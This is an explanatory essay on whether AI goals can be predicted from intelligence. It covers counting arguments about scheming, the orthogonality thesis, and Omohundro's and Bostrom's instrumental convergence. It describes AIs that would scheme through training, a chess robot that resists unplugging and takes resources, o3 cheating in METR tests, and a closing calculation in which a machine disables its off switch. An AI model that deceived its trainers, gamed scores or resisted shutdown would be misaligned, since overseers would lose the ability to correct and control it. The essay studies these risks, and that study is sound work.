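Some later arguments did judge what was likely by counting possible goals. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether AIs might scheme, that is, behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals afterwards. Almost any goal gives a schemer a reason to score well until nobody can correct it, whereas a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, one might expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

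The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Imagine training a neural network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and in the experiment they cited, the network saw only 992 of the problems. A network that has learned to add must give the one correct answer to every other problem. A network that has merely memorized its 992 examples can answer the rest in any way at all. The number of ways to do so is

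19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has more than 430 million digits. Only one of these ways is addition, so the counting argument predicts that the network will memorize. In practice, networks learn to add.

Networks can also learn the wrong thing. Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training does not produce these bad networks, even though they are usually close to the good ones, so it does not sample at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

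Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome is equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one. It works for dice because manufacturers make them fair. Elsewhere its results depend on how someone divides the outcomes. For example, any event has a 50 percent chance if the only options are that it happens or doesn't. They concluded that the chance of scheming arising by itself was perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* similarly compared such reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found. That argument fails because evolution keeps what works and builds on it, so it doesn't have to find a whole protein by chance.

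In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody counts lists of answers when it should count networks. A simple rule takes up little of a network's capacity and leaves the rest free to vary, so far more networks carry out a simple rule than a complicated one. Counting networks could therefore predict that they learn to add. But Byrnes thought the counting argument still worked for scheming. If a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal, training does not favor one such goal over another. He accepted that counting would be negligible evidence of danger if there were other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

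Another commenter cited a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training rounds fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would also have fitted the new examples. The commenter took this as evidence that training favours simple goals, but noted that the simplest goal might not be the one people want.

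The parody succeeds against anyone who treats all goals as equally likely. It does not support a figure as low as 0.1 percent, because refuting an argument for scheming is not the same as finding evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope only briefly listed some reasons to think that training disfavours scheming. The video game also shows that training can favour the wrong goal, since going right was as simple as collecting coins and fitted the original examples just as well.

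Yudkowsky has since moved from arguing about which goals are possible to arguing about which are likely. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, AIs will aim at the wrong things "because there are many ways to perform well in training". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that its case for alien preferences in trained AIs is not rooted in evidence. The 2008 map cannot settle this disagreement because it contains no information about training.

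### An experiment with God and a supercomputer

People find it easy to make predictions about intelligent machines even though, on this view, intelligence alone predicts no goal. Yudkowsky blamed the habit of putting oneself in the other mind's place, which produces an answer however little one knows. His main evidence was the story experiments in Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996).

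Barrett and Keil divided 52 university students at random among three versions of a memory test. In the main version, 22 students listened to eight short stories about God. After each story, they were given a series of statements and had about two seconds to decide whether the story had included each one. In one story, a boy swimming in a river catches his leg between two rocks and prays for help. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long pushes one of the rocks aside. One test statement was that God had just finished answering the other prayer. The story does not include this, but someone who pictures God as a person doing one thing at a time may remember that it did.

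The correct answer to all 22 statements of this kind was no. The students were right 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for 44 ordinary statements about the stories. On a questionnaire about their beliefs, 94 percent had agreed that God can do several mental activities at once, and none had said that God is in only one place at a time.

Another 15 students heard the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer that the United Nations had built by the year 4093. Uncomp consisted of motionless microscopic disks covering the whole earth, had no central processor, and could do many things in many places at once. In a short quiz on this description, 14 students made no mistakes and the other made one. But on the memory test they got only 49.1 percent of the relevant statements right, compared with 81.5 percent of the ordinary ones, and some remembered Uncomp moving.

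The result for Uncomp is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's summary suggests. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the students may have found the questions about Uncomp confusing and not pictured a person. The score for God was clearly below chance. Barrett and Keil thought Uncomp was probably too new and complicated for the students to apply what they had learned about it, and that the students may have fallen back on a human model because it was easier. They also warned that Uncomp was not a proper substitute for God.

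Yudkowsky left out a follow-up in which people largely avoided the mistake. Barrett and Keil gave 81 students printed copies of the stories and as much time as they wanted. To allow for general carelessness, they divided each student's accuracy on the relevant statements by their accuracy on the ordinary ones.

| Main character, and what the students knew | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46 percent |
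| God, whom students were told to imagine as radically different from a human | 56 percent |
| God, with no special instructions | 62 percent |
| God, after a survey about God's properties | 77 percent |
| Three invented beings, Mog, Beebo and Swek, with written descriptions to consult | 93 percent |

A general warning that God was unlike a human did not help, but a specific description of an invented being helped a great deal. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to predict an AI by reasoning from how its particular mind works, since remembering that AIs are different may not be enough.

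In a third study, 13 new participants retold four of the stories, none of them about Uncomp, in their own words. Half of the 52 retellings added human limitations to God. Yudkowsky's chapter combines these studies, as if the same people had stated their beliefs and then retold the stories.

Researchers have disagreed about what the experiments show. Westh (2006) argued in *Anthropomorphism in God Concepts* that the data do not support the conclusions drawn from them. But *Representations of God's Mind* (2016), a review of research in several fields, also reports that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds much more clearly in what they say than in their implicit responses.

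The experiments did not cover motives. Uncomp would have been a poor subject for such a test because Barrett and Keil told the students that it had one program for ethics and another for emotions, so a student who expected it to be kind would have been following that description.

### The bug-eyed monster

Yudkowsky's example of the bug-eyed monster, the alien that carries off a woman in a torn dress on old magazine covers, does involve a motive. He used it again in *Mind Projection Fallacy* (2008), where he noted that the aliens never go after men in torn shirts. The title is the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term for treating a fact about one's own mind as a fact about the world. Someone who calls an event mysterious, for instance, may be describing their own ignorance while thinking they are describing the event. The artist made the same mistake by treating the woman's attractiveness as a property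 of the woman, and didn't have to think "this alien is like me" to make it.

A later explanation can hide this mistake. Suppose someone pictures the alien chasing the woman and then, when a friend asks why it would, suggests that it is collecting specimens for research. The explanation contains no human desire, but the person came up with it to defend what they had already pictured. Yudkowsky called this rationalization. He argued that if a person's own instincts produced the picture, anthropomorphism caused the belief, however neutral the reasons sound.

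He was right about the cause of the belief. But as with the films about rebellious machines, a suspicious origin does not make a prediction false, so other people's arguments still need to be checked step by step. His warning is more useful to people examining their own predictions, because they can ask whether they would have found the argument convincing if it had led to a different conclusion.

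### The giant cheesecake fallacy

Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic also describes a mistake people can make without imagining the machine's feelings. He called it the giant cheesecake fallacy, which means inferring that an AI will do something from the fact that it could. In his example, someone reasons that more intelligent beings can make larger cheesecakes and that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion does not follow, because the superintelligence might have no motive to make any.

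He gave three examples, and in each he put the missing assumption in brackets:

- A powerful AI could overcome all resistance and wipe out humanity (and would decide to), so we should not build AI.
- A powerful AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives (and would decide to), so we should build AI.
- AI will be able to do most jobs more easily than people, including science and art (and will decide to do them), so people will have nothing to do and will "starve or watch television".

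The examples show that optimists and pessimists can make the same mistake. Yudkowsky specified that these chains of reasoning are fallacies when they stand alone, so an argument that also gives a good reason to expect the motive avoids the mistake.

The extermination example can also be repaired without predicting what the AI will want. A person might say that a machine could kill everyone and nobody knows whether it would. That is a reason for caution even if the chance is well below half, just as people keep away from an unfamiliar dog without being sure that it bites. Similarly, a fair chance of new cures is a reason to go ahead. These arguments avoid the fallacy because they treat the AI's motive as uncertain instead of taking it for granted.

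### An AI that can rewrite itself

Yudkowsky used the fallacy to answer the many people who told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI could change its own code and break any constraint programmers put there. He replied that the ability to change its goals does not give an AI a reason to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people do not die. An AI that wanted people to be safe would have the same reason to leave that goal alone.

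An AI that rewrites itself might change its goals by accident. To address this, Yudkowsky drew on how engineers check computer chips, which then had as many as 155 million transistors. A human suggests the main steps of a proof that the design is correct, a program fills in the details, and a simple checker verifies each step. A proof with ten billion steps can therefore be as reliable as one with ten. An AI that could both invent designs and verify them this way might rewrite itself many times without altering its goals.

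Yudkowsky also pointed out that "Friendly AI is impossible" is a claim about every possible mind, so one counterexample would refute it. Humans are minds, and some of them are nice and wish they were nicer. The counting argument he had used against people who expected all AIs to be good works equally well against people who say that none can be.

The comparison with the pill is convincing for a machine whose goals are already what its makers intended. It doesn't help with a constraint that conflicts with the machine's goals, because the machine then has a motive to remove it, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2001. It also doesn't cover changes that developers make by training the machine further. And a proof requires an exact statement of what is to be proved. Chip designers have one for multiplication, but the developers of a language model have nothing comparable for wanting people to be safe.

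### When people supply the motive

Yudkowsky's example about jobs looks less like a fallacy now. He was right that the argument leaves out a motive, but the motive need not belong to the AI. Employers want work done cheaply, so developers train models to write software and answer customers, then sell access to the models. An AI can replace a translator without wanting to translate, because its developers trained it to carry out the request and someone pays for the result. Whether people would then starve or watch television depends on who receives the income and what governments do with it.

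Patients, drug companies and governments also want cures and will direct AI towards finding them. Hardly anyone wants to exterminate humanity, so human intentions give less reason to expect AI to do that, though some smaller groups do want to use it to build weapons. Pessimists about AI itself usually rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and stay in operation.

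Asking only what an AI would want can miss much of what it will do. If a system mostly follows instructions, its users' wishes are often a better guide to its behavior than any theory of its own goals. Those wishes become a less reliable guide when the system works unsupervised for long periods, because more of its decisions then depend on what it learned in training.

### Capability and motive as separate parts

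Yudkowsky had to treat capability and motive as separate parts of a mind to say that an AI could do something but might not want to. He admitted that this separation is itself anthropomorphic, and that minds in general need not be divided this way.

Yudkowsky's idea of an optimization process avoids some of the difficulty because it lets people infer a target from results. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla make a working car, so a process must have aimed at that fraction. We can make sense of the Corolla by assuming that its designer was trying to make a vehicle. We infer that aim from the car itself, and could not have predicted it from knowing only that the designer was intelligent.

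Belrose and Pope went further and denied that an AI must have an underlying goal. In their view, an AI learns many habits that suit different situations, and people describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal when that is convenient. They imagined a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. It would be natural to describe this system as wanting to avoid lawsuits. But if the model proposed an enormous number of plans, they expected the second program to pick one that merely scored as safe, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They did not expect it to pick a clever plot to blackmail the hospital's managers.

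The example is a good reason not to assume that every system with a scoring rule is scheming. It is less reassuring about safety, since the patient still doesn't get the operation. It also complicates Yudkowsky's view that intelligence and goals can vary independently. If a system learns its abilities and goals from the same training, some possible combinations may be very hard to produce.

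## Whether a goal can be inferred from intelligence

By 2008 Yudkowsky had argued in a book chapter and several blog posts that goals cannot be predicted from intelligence alone, but he had not named the claim. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-edited the volume containing Yudkowsky's chapter, called it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and stated it precisely. Most later critics have argued with Bostrom's version.

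### The thesis and the arguments for it

Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along the bottom and final goals up the side. Each point on the graph is a possible agent, and its height can't be inferred from its position along the bottom. So an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have "more or less any final goal".

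By intelligence, Bostrom meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Such skill can serve almost any goal, such as curing diseases or, in one of his examples, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The words "more or less" in his thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

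Bostrom expected the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would form true beliefs about right and wrong, and that these beliefs would move it to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Bostrom thought the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral ones. It might be highly intelligent without forming beliefs about right and wrong. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires, yet still pursued a goal.

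Bostrom also used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, and Bostrom did not need to disagree, because the man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and obey, but a machine could be unable to understand them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

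The thesis is hard to refute partly because this definition of intelligence is so narrow. A critic can accept it and still doubt that a machine could become very powerful with that kind of intelligence alone.

### What Bostrom kept and what he left out

Bostrom began, as Yudkowsky had, with the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were almost identical, so they are close neighbours in that space. He then quoted Yudkowsky's passage about the bug-eyed monster on the magazine covers to show how readily people expect human motives where there is no reason for them.

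He added that a real alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things, so it could be less like us than the monster is.

The table shows what happened to the main corrections of 2001 to 2008. "Dropped" means that Bostrom's paper has no equivalent.

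| Correction of 2001 to 2008 | Where it went | Form it took in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine does not become kind by becoming clever | Orthogonality | We cannot assume that a superintelligence will care about others |
| A machine does not come to resent people by becoming clever | Orthogonality | Resentment is one of the evolved motives that an AI need not have |
| The power to do something is not a wish to do it (the giant cheesecake fallacy) | Orthogonality | Intelligence is skill in pursuing a goal, whatever the goal is |
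| No argument persuades every possible mind | Orthogonality, in a more cautious form | Even if moral facts move every fully rational agent, a machine can be intelligent without being fully rational |
| A mind need not value itself | Divided between two theses | Survival need not be a final goal, but it is useful for most final goals |
| An AI would not choose to change its final goals | Instrumental convergence | Keeping its goals helps an agent achieve them, with some exceptions |
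| A machine could use people as raw material without hating them | Instrumental convergence | Resources are useful for almost any goal |
| Intricate instincts do not appear in code by chance | Mostly dropped | Only the contrast between evolved aliens and AIs remains |
| A reasoning AI would not turn retaliation into an instinct | Dropped | None |
| An AI would not flatter itself as human leaders do | Dropped | None |

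Most of what Bostrom left out concerned the causes of motives. His orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not have to explain how instincts arise, and it does not answer Yudkowsky's 2001 question, "Where would these goals come from?" This makes it easier to defend than Yudkowsky's claim but less useful for predicting what a particular way of building AI will produce.

### Hibbard's reply

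Others besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom also separated motives from means. Economists and decision theorists had long described a rational agent by how likely it thinks each outcome is and, separately, how much it values that outcome. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal for machines that love humans Yudkowsky had criticized, pointed out that AI researchers made the same separation.

Hibbard's proposal used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The reward defines what the system should achieve, and the learning method finds ways to achieve it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused this general framework with one kind of neural network. He wrote that reinforcement learning simply separates an AI's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky "makes the same separation in his own discussions of AI goals".

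Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with the goal of making people smile might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard called this a contradiction, since the AI would be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Hibbard's own distinction between what an AI knows and what it is rewarded for answers this objection. An AI could know the difference between a human face and a picture of a smiley face, but if its reward counted both as smiles, it would have no reason to prefer the human face. His stronger argument was that developers could train even a simple network to distinguish the two. This makes the failure avoidable but still possible.

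*The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) repeats the example with more detail about the training. People show an AI examples of happy, smiling humans and label them as valuable. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is clever enough to build molecular machines, it makes smiley faces instead. Yudkowsky added that the worry was not AIs "spontaneously developing emotional resentment".

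### Possible goals and predictable goals

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. It also does not imply that a superintelligence will probably have a bad goal.

Caplan objected to this gap in 2016. He called the fact that AIs are not automatically nice "a flimsy reason to worry", since no species is automatically nice, including ours. He argued that Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise to reach an alarming conclusion, namely that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this premise plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly accuses writers on AI risk of defending a modest claim about what is possible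 and then relying on a claim about what is likely.

The criticism is fair when applied to anyone who treats the thesis as a forecast. But the modest claim matters to someone who would otherwise feel sure that a clever machine will be good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the claim this way, taking the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or dislike power. People should therefore not be extremely confident about a system's values before they deploy it.

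Bostrom also denied that the thesis makes a machine's goals unpredictable, and described three ways to predict them. One is to know what the designers wanted and have reason to think they succeeded. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, gives the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers had good reason to expect it to play towards a win, even though they couldn't foresee its moves.

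Another way to predict a machine's behaviour applies when people make the machine directly from a human template, such as a detailed computer copy of a particular brain. The copy might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after it became superintelligent, though Bostrom warned that copying or later improvements could easily corrupt them. The remaining way is instrumental convergence, which allows some predictions even when nobody knows the machine's final goal.

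A copy of a human brain is an exception to the warnings against anthropomorphism. Someone who expects it to have human motives has a causal reason for it and is not just imagining being the machine. Bostrom therefore claimed only that intelligence by itself gives no reason to expect human motives, not that every AI would be alien. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but it learns mostly from text that people wrote, so whether it inherits anything like human motives depends on its training.

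### Weaker and stronger forms

In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis but wrote that, "taken literally", it is false. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not remain highly intelligent, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function. Armstrong therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He defended the narrower claim that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals" of the remaining kinds.

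He argued for this by considering what follows if it is false. If no efficient AI could have some goal *G*, then a human society that badly wanted to build an AI with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No pattern of rewards could train such an AI, and no course of evolution could produce one. This is implausible for most goals, since people have pursued all sorts of aims very cleverly.

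Armstrong also argued from the possibility of an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. Someone could connect the oracle to a less intelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The second AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent system that makes paperclips, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build the oracle. A critic could claim that any oracle intelligent enough to give useful answers would recognize the purpose of the questions and refuse to answer. But the critic would then need to explain why nobody could build an oracle that just answered.

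Armstrong distinguished two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligences that people build. Under "incompleteness", some large categories of goals would be out of reach. Under "convergence", all such machines would end up with one of a few goals. He thought convergence very unlikely, because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it. He was less sure about incompleteness. He acknowledged that his arguments were theoretical and that real developers would probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For them, he wrote, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

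In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky later distinguished a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that a mind with a given goal is possible. The strong form is that such a mind need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Suppose aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We could plan factories, do research and remember to eat, all in order to make paperclips. According to the strong form, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well.

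The article also addresses the objection that this kind of argument proves too much. If the vast number of possible minds shows that some want paperclips, it also shows that some believe 2 + 2 = 5, yet we would expect those minds to be bad at engineering. Yudkowsky conceded that the argument from numbers alone supports only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. The better argument is that a false belief about arithmetic makes a machine's plans worse, while a preference for paperclips only changes what the plans are for. A machine can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce without any view about what is good, because that is a factual question.

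Even the strong form does not cover every method of building AI. Yudkowsky noted that some designs can have goals only about their own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily give them a goal about diamonds in the outside world. The argument that people need to work on AI goals therefore also depends on what he called implementation dependence, the claim that the methods available to humans can produce both AIs with good values and AIs without them.

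Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thought Yudkowsky was too confident. In the comments he called 99 percent confidence in one reading of the orthogonality thesis "clearly crazy". He could imagine that only some goals remain stable in a powerful AI, perhaps because trainers can properly supervise only goals about the AI's own sensory data. But he expected human values to be more likely to be ruled out than the goal of making paperclips, so he thought most plausible ways the thesis could be false would be bad news. His example shows that machines would not necessarily be good if the thesis were false.

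### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They thought the first premise requires general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of pursuing a given goal. If so, the two premises don't form a valid argument.

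Müller and Cannon imagined a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. To do that, it must reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon asked why it could not then also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argued that humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

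The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but doubted that it would often change them, because an AI would judge any new goal by the goal it already has. Yudkowsky's example of the murder pill rests on the same reasoning. Häggström described an exception, in which a more powerful AI orders an AI that wants paperclips to change its goal. The more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip AI refuses, and promises a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip AI accepts, because that is how it gets the most paperclips.

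In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung relied on the difference between knowing what is moral and wanting to do it. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers without wanting to act on their conclusions.

These replies show that the case for risk does not depend on the AI being unable to think about ethics. But they assume that a machine has a definite final goal and judges any change by that goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges this assumption. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has.

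If this is correct, a perfectly rational machine could drop its paperclip goal, but the argument does not show that it would adopt a moral goal instead. A designer could also build a machine that protects its goals even if rationality does not require it. The harder question for both sides is whether trained systems have final goals as definite as those in the examples. Humans mostly do not, which may be why we can revise our goals.

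### If moral knowledge motivates

Häggström's reply works only if "better" has no meaning for the AI apart from its own goal. He saw that a moral realist would reject this. The realist needs moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and act on. Häggström called this a "tall order" but did not claim to have refuted it. He also admitted that his own position was partly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip AI could not see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that an AI that changed its mind in this way would never have had paperclips as its real final goal. That answer assumes the point in dispute, that such stable final goals are possible.

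Many philosophers accept some of the claims the realist needs. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. These figures do not show how many hold both views, and Dung thought realists were more likely than others to reject internalism.

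Dung's main reply was that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If someone teaches ethics expertly but never feels any pull to behave well, a strict internalist will say that this person merely uses moral words and does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong. The internalist can say the same of a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. The machine would be just as intelligent and dangerous, which Dung called "not comforting".

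A definition therefore cannot protect us, but someone could still claim that understanding moral truths would cause any mind to care about them. That claim needs evidence of how the understanding produces the motive, and human examples are not enough, because humans already have social instincts. Even a machine that did care might not spare us. Häggström pointed out that if morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel the most pleasure.

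At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström also described a position between the two extremes. An AI's goals might drift as it reflects and eventually settle at one of several stable points. In that case, developers could not give it whatever goal they liked, but they would still have to start it near a stable point that was good for people.

### Whether learning requires particular values

Some critics argue that intelligence and values develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggested that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He cited evidence that psychopaths have difficulties in thinking that extend beyond morality. If he is right, training a machine to be generally intelligent may also tend to make it sensitive to morality. Dung replied that a machine able to detect moral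 features might still not care about them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. In living things, the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind could become intelligent without valuing anything, but a weaker reason to expect any particular values, since sharks and sheep both learn what they need to know, though their needs differ greatly. An AI also does not have to find food or raise young while it learns.

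*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that weird minds are possible. It denies only that an AI which reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay committed to a crude final goal from training. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis but weakens forecasts in which a superintelligence pursues paperclips forever. The essay does not claim that the AI's later goals would be safe for people.

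According to Dung, someone who wants to refute the thesis must show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thought that the evidence from reinforcement learning so far supports the thesis, because developers can train a system to do well by almost any measure, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because that collected points. But these programs had narrow skills, and Dung left open whether such varied rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. A high score also does not prove that the score is the program's goal, as the AI that went right instead of looking for the coin illustrates.

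### What experiments on models can show

The weak form of the thesis claims only that a highly intelligent machine could have a goal such as making paperclips as its only goal. Building one such machine would prove the claim for that goal, but no number of well-behaved machines could refute it.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI models' decisions in situations from science fiction, overlooks this. It presents its results as a challenge to the thesis, on the grounds that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. The results may be good news about the models tested, but developers had trained such models on human writing and then rewarded them for acceptable answers, so the results cannot show what intelligence would produce by itself.

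In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett accepted that more capable models now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but attributed this largely to expensive safety training. A capable model without that training does not show the same agreement. The thesis can therefore hold even if intelligence and good behaviour are strongly correlated in the AIs that companies sell.

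In nine studies of their own, with 3,895 participants, they found that people infer both moral ability and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. In some of the studies, participants rated an AI, read that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent, and then rated it as more moral, but also as more dangerous. Because these studies cover motives, they are much better evidence than Barrett and Keil's for the habit that Yudkowsky described, at least in its hopeful form.

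Experiments can provide more evidence about how likely bad goals are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the evidence for catastrophic goals is still too weak. In one experiment, for example, a simple AI learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. The paper is right that such simple systems are poor evidence about advanced AI, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. In METR's tests, o3 cheated even though it could tell that users did not want it to.

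A more direct test of the strong form would be to train copies of the same model towards different goals and compare how well they plan and learn. If the copies with harmful goals were consistently less capable, even after extra training, that would count against the strong form. If all the copies did equally well, that would support it for models of that ability. Researchers would still have to check that each copy had its intended goal and was not just acting as if it did. The result also might not hold for a machine far more intelligent than those tested.

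## Whether a machine without human instincts would still resist people

It may be possible to predict how a machine would react if someone tried to switch it off, even if nobody can work out its final goal from its intelligence. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, thought that almost any advanced machine would resist. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including drives to protect themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Rebellious machines in films also do these things, but out of resentment, which has no part in Omohundro's argument.

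In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) predicted that a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The robot can't win games while it is off, so its goal gives it a reason to stay on. More energy and computing power would help it win more games, and its goal gives no weight to the people it takes them from. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", though the robot would have no feelings about its victims.

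Omohundro found this argument surprisingly hard to get across. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout at him.

Omohundro gave the chess robot a single clear goal. To extend the argument to other designs, he claimed that advanced systems would come to act as if they had one too. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standard, and a rival could charge them for each trip. Omohundro thought that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploited them, and would therefore end up behaving as if it were maximizing a single score.

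This is the weakest part of his case. A system can keep inconsistent preferences for a long time if it cannot rewrite itself and no rival exploits them. Consistency also does not determine what a system prefers, so a machine with perfectly consistent preferences could still prefer to let its operators switch it off.

Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent has to struggle against. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, even though nobody has a drive to do it.

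### The arithmetic of an off switch

Suppose a machine's only goal is a finished catalogue for a library. If it keeps running, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing. The operators plan to switch it off tonight, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will then complete the catalogue. The machine could try to disable the switch, and the attempt would succeed 70 percent of the time. If it failed, the operators would lose patience with the whole project, and the chance of a finished catalogue would fall to 10 percent. The machine compares

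accepting: 0.20

resisting: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66.

The machine resists even though it places no value on its own survival. With these figures, resisting is the better choice whenever it has more than a 12.5 percent chance of working. A machine with the same goal would therefore accept the switch if it were too weak to have that chance.

The result also depends on what happens after the operators turn the machine off. If they are certain to give the catalogue to another machine that is just as good, the chance of success is 90 percent whether or not the first machine stays on, so resisting does not improve it.

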